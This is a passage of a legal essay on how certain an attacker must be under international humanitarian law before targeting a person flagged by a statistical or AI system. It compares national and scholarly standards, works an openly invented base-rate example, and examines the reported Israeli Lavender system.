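Israel accepts parts of the Protocol as customary law. The most important Israeli authority on doubt about civilian status is the Supreme Court's judgment of December 2006 in the Targeted Killings case, a challenge to the army's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. The judges held that all of Article 51(3), the rule on direct participation in hostilities, is customary, including its time limit, which the government had disputed.

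The court treated members of the armed groups as civilians who could lose their protection, and did not create a separate category for them. It required the army to have well-founded information about who such a person is and what he does before attacking him. The judges described the army's burden of proof as heavy and required careful verification in cases of doubt. They also ruled out killing where a less harmful means, such as arrest, is available, and required an independent investigation after an attack.

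This standard is demanding, but it is not quite the doubt rule. The judges relied on the ICRC study's commentary for the duty to verify, and that commentary sets no default for close cases. They were also dealing mainly with doubt about conduct. Because they had classed the fighters as civilians, they did not need to decide what the army should do when it cannot tell whether a person is a civilian, which is the question Article 50(1) addresses.

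Goodman nevertheless counts Israel among the states outside the Protocol whose positions contradict the Pentagon's 2015 denial. He cites an Israeli High Court decision and three paragraphs of a 2009 government paper on Israel's operation in Gaza. Both sources support the view that Israel takes doubt seriously. But an army can tell its soldiers to treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians without accepting that customary law requires it, as the American handbook of 2019 shows.

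Israel's official statements since October 2023 have not clarified its position on cases of doubt. *Israel's Rewriting of the Law of War* (Rubenstein 2023) examines the government's statements on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. That is a separate question from whether a person is a civilian, because an attacker weighs harm to bystanders only after deciding that the target is lawful. In April 2024, responding to press reports about an AI targeting system, the Israeli military said that under international law, anyone identified as a member of an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target. It did not say how sure the army must be of the identification.

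Targeting by membership changes what the army has to prove. Under the 2006 judgment, intelligence officers must connect a man to hostile acts, although someone who joins a group and carries out repeated attacks does not regain protection between them. If membership is enough, the officers have to show only that he belongs to the military wing, whatever his job in it and whatever he is doing that day.

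Evidence of membership also stays useful for longer than evidence of a particular act. If a man joined the military wing last year, that may still count against him unless something suggests that he has left, whereas planting a bomb last year is weak evidence that he is taking part in hostilities now. The likely mistakes differ too. Hamas has run a government as well as a fighting force, so the army may mistake a policeman, a civil servant or a former member for a fighter.

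This uncertainty is about status, so it is closer to the wording of Article 50(1) than the doubt the Supreme Court considered in 2006. A state that targets people based on their membership in a group therefore has a greater need for a position on the doubt rule. No official Israeli text appears to settle whether the government accepts a presumption of civilian status as customary law, or what would be enough to overcome it.

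## How certain must an attacker be before attacking a flagged person?

States that accept the doubt rule disagree about how much certainty overcomes it. Some tell soldiers to hold fire until they are sure, while others let commanders weigh their doubts against the consequences of not attacking. The difference matters a great deal for a flagged person, someone whom a statistical or AI system has scored as probably a fighter, because the attacker may know almost nothing else about him. The system's error rates can also quantify doubts that soldiers normally leave vague.

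### The standards, from strict to loose

New Zealand has the strictest wording. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Manual of Armed Forces Law*, the head of the force orders its members to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian "until they are sure that he or she is not". They must not be reckless about their own safety, and they may consider the person's clothes, equipment and behaviour. If the doubt is about whether the person is directly participating in hostilities, only a "reasonable doubt" rules out an attack. This doesn't prove that New Zealand thinks the law requires certainty, because its orders may set a higher standard than the law does, and a footnote to this order cites a judgment that requires less certainty.

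In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY convicted a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that nobody may attack a person "when it is not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, given the attacker's circumstances and information. An attacker can hold a reasonable belief and still have some doubt. But the word "believe" implies some minimum level of certainty, since people don't usually believe things they think are probably false.

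The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare instead sets the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire. This test looks at what a reasonable attacker would do, rather than what he would believe, as in Galić. The two tests usually give the same answer, but if enough were at stake, a reasonable attacker might fire without quite believing that the target was a fighter.

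The ICRC's standard is harder to rank because it depends on the situation. Its 2009 guidance sets the standard at "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", taking into account the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake could do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. A patrol under fire can't achieve much certainty, but planners who have a week to study a man at home can, so for them the ICRC's standard may be stricter than the Galić test.

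Britain presumes a person is a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information. Under the British manual, this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that military needs therefore help determine which doubts count as substantial.

Another state's manual explicitly requires any doubt left after all feasible precautions to be "weighed up against the consequences of not attacking". Radončić and Stanley-Ryan quote this on Articles of War without naming the state, which appears to be Norway. This approach may not require any minimum level of certainty.

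The 2023 DoD Manual is close to the Galić test because it requires an honest and reasonable belief that the target is lawful. But it also lets commanders consider the expected military advantage, which brings it closer to Norway's standard. The 2015 text was the least strict of these standards, since it required little more than good faith and something better than speculation.

### Policy standards and percentages

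American forces have often worked to stricter standards than these. In Iraq, their rules of engagement required "positive identification", which meant "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, both about the target and that no non-combatants would be harmed. These were policies, which a government can drop without changing its view of the law. Schmitt and Schauss therefore deny that the widespread use of positive identification shows that the law requires any specific level of certainty.

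None of these courts, governments or expert groups gives a percentage. Geoff Corn comes closest, borrowing a scale from American constitutional law on searches. For civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, he proposes a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually understand as more likely than not. For unconventional targets outside areas of active hostilities, he proposes something like "clear and convincing" proof.

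Intelligence analysts do use percentages, but the words attached to them can mislead. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, notes that American analysts may call something "likely" when they put its probability at 55%. A commander who hears that a man is "likely" a fighter could assume the probability is much higher, and attack without realising how weak the evidence is. A probability of 55% would just meet Corn's test for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, but it falls well short of "clear and convincing" proof.

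### Trading doubt against the value of the target

Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea of a fixed threshold. They argue that a more valuable target justifies more doubt, and express this as a formula. An attack on a doubtful target is lawful when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability on the left combines the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon kills him, and how closely his death is tied to the effect the attacker wants. The probability on the right combines the chance that the identification is wrong with the chance that the weapon kills. "Harm" here means harm to the person attacked if he is a civilian, not harm to bystanders.

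The formula becomes simpler when the target is a person. The weapon is equally likely to kill him whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so that term cancels. Assume also that a fighter's death is sure to have the desired effect, and call the probability that he is a fighter *p*. The attack is then lawful if

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > value of the harm ÷ value of the effect.

If the attacker values the effect of killing a fighter as highly as the life of a civilian killed by mistake, *p* must be above 50%. If the effect is worth three times as much, *p* must be above 25%, and if it is worth a third as much, above 75%. Schmitt and Schauss offer the formula as a way of thinking and warn against applying it mechanically, since nobody can measure these values. In their example, disrupting enemy command during a battle may justify an attack despite a significant risk of misidentification, while the same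 risk might rule out an attack on a low-level fighter.

One problem is that the formula weakens civilian protection when the attacker thinks the stakes are high. The attacker estimates those stakes, often from the same intelligence that is in doubt. Suppose an informant says a man commands a brigade. If the informant is unreliable, the man may be a civilian, but under the formula his supposed rank makes it easier to justify killing him.

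On the Articles of War blog, Schmitt defends the approach by comparing it to proportionality, where a large military advantage can justify more civilian harm. The comparison is weaker than it looks because proportionality concerns bystanders, whom the attacker is not trying to hit, whereas here the civilian is the target. The ICTY judges in Galić found that the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for military necessity.

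Schmitt and Schauss's formula never allows an attack on a known civilian, since the left side is then zero. But an attacker who fires at 25% certainty thinks the man is probably a civilian. That is hard to reconcile with the reasonable-belief test, or with Schmitt's own view, in the same post, that an attacker has an affirmative duty to conclude that the target is a military objective.

Adil Haque proposes a standard under which the evidence that someone is a lawful target must, at a minimum, clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not and be solid enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law. They may be right about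 how steeply Haque's standard rises, but his minimum fits the Galić test better than their formula does.

### An invented example

The probability that a flagged person is a fighter depends on the base rate, which is the share of fighters among the people screened. In a hypothetical example, an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 (1%) are fighters. Its system flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians.

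If the system wrongly flags 5% of 990,000 civilians, it flags 49,500 civilians and only 9,000 fighters, so only about 15% of flagged people are fighters. The army can raise this share by reducing the system's false alarms or by adding an independent check. Such a check could, for example, confirm as fighters 80% of the flagged fighters and 4% of the flagged civilians.

| Method | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share who are fighters |
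|---|---|---|---|
| System flags 5% of civilians | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| System flags 1% of civilians | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| System flags 5%, then an independent check | 7,200 | 1,980 | 78% |
| System flags 0.1% of civilians | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The next table shows whether each standard would permit an attack on someone on these lists if the army had no other information, couldn't feasibly get any, and faced no immediate threat from the person. The answers are inferences from the wording.

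| Standard | 15% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand: sure | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Galić: reasonable belief | No | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Air and missile manual: reasonable attacker | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| ICRC: achievable certainty | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Britain: substantial doubt | No | No | Unclear | Probably |
| DoD Manual, 2023 | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
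| Norway: doubt against cost of not attacking | Depends on cost | Depends on cost | Depends on cost | Depends on cost |
| DoD Manual, 2015 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| Schmitt and Schauss: effect must be worth more than | 5.5 times the harm | 1.1 times | 0.28 times | 0.11 times |

When a flagged person has a 15% chance of being a fighter, the list has more than five civilians for every fighter, and most of the standards would prohibit the attack. The 2015 DoD Manual could allow it. A flagged person is about fifteen times as likely to be a fighter as someone picked at random, so a commander could argue that the flag was real information and not speculation, and the Manual's text required little else. Norway's approach and the formula could also permit the attack if the target seemed important enough.

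The main disagreement is at 78%. Many people would say they believed something that was 78% likely, but a 22% chance of killing a civilian is also a substantial doubt in the ordinary sense. The standards give no way to choose between these descriptions. Britain's answers are less firm than they appear in the table, even at 48%, because of its caveat about preserving the military situation.

A soldier who fires at one man with 78% confidence may be right, but an officer who approves the whole list knows in advance that about 1,980 of the 9,180 people on it are civilians, though not which ones. Article 50(1) refers to "a person", and none of these standards addresses whether a level of doubt that is acceptable for one attack is also acceptable for thousands.

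### Can a score settle the matter?

There is no obvious legal reason why a score could never be enough. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) points out that a uniform is also indirect evidence. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is a very reliable sign of that. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a system can combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people with that combination of signs turn out to be fighters.

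But the duty to verify comes before any question of remaining doubt. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Voss quotes, tells attackers to seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt". A flag that is right 90% of the time leaves more than slight doubt. An army that receives such a flag must therefore investigate further, by watching the person or consulting another source, if it feasibly can.

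Wolf argues that the duty also covers the system's design: which signs it uses, how high a score it requires and how the army later finds the person. An army should begin by measuring how often the system is wrong. If the error rate is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

However, it is easy to measure the wrong rate. Wolf defines the false-positive rate as the share of non-targets that the system classifies as targets, but illustrates it with a different quantity, the share of people classified as targets who are civilians (two in ten). In the invented example, the system wrongly flags 5% of civilians, but 85% of the people it flags are civilians. An army that reported only the 5% would make its list look far safer than it was.

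Requiring a higher score will let some fighters escape, which is a military disadvantage. In one of Wolf's illustrations, 99% of people who show every sign are fighters, but half of all fighters don't show every sign. Wolf thinks a precaution is feasible, and so required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. An army might therefore be able to justify a lower cut-off under the verification duty. It would still have to satisfy the doubt rule afterwards, so the fact that a better system would be too slow does not make a cheap and inaccurate one lawful.

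Human review helps most when the reviewer has information that the system did not use. The check in the invented example raises the share of fighters from 15% to 78% only because it is independent. If the analyst only reviewed the same phone records and passed half of the wrongly flagged civilians instead of 4%, the share would be about 23%. Voss describes two habits that make such mistakes more likely. Analysts tend to treat uncertain evidence as either true or false, and they look for facts that confirm what they already think. Confirmation bias contributed to a 2021 American strike in Kabul that hit an aid worker the military had mistaken for a member of Islamic State.

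### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. As Wolf summarises it, Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents from 1 to 100. Anyone above a set threshold became a potential target. According to the investigation, an officer then checked only that the person was male, because the groups had no known female operatives. A second system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when the man reached home, and an attack followed.

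Israel replied that critics should look at the whole targeting process, and that its forces verify targets as they would without AI. Wolf also cites a *Washington Post* report from December 2024 for the scores and the check on sex. But in November 2025 Wolf still described the factual basis of the +972 report as debated, and used the report as an illustration without accepting its account of events.

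The legal answer depends heavily on which account is right. If Israeli analysts independently investigated each person, Lavender only provided leads, and the answer depends on how good the investigation was. If they checked only that the person was male, the check added very little. In the invented example, if half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, removing them would raise the share of fighters from 15% to just 27%. The improvement would be smaller still if the system already flagged mostly men.

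Lavender's real figures could be much better than the invented ones, but checking only a target's sex would still be hard to defend under the verification duty. An army that can wait for a man to come home usually has time to find out more about him. Tracking him there also adds a chance of error. If the tracking system found the right man 95% of the time and otherwise led to a civilian, accuracy would fall from 78% on the list to about 74% at the time of the attack.

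Even the formula that Schmitt and Schauss propose gives limited help to an army that attacks people from a list like this. It allows the most doubt when the target is exceptionally valuable, but armed groups have few commanders, so a system that scores a whole population will mostly find ordinary members. Killing an ordinary member usually achieves less, so the formula requires the army to be more certain of who he is.
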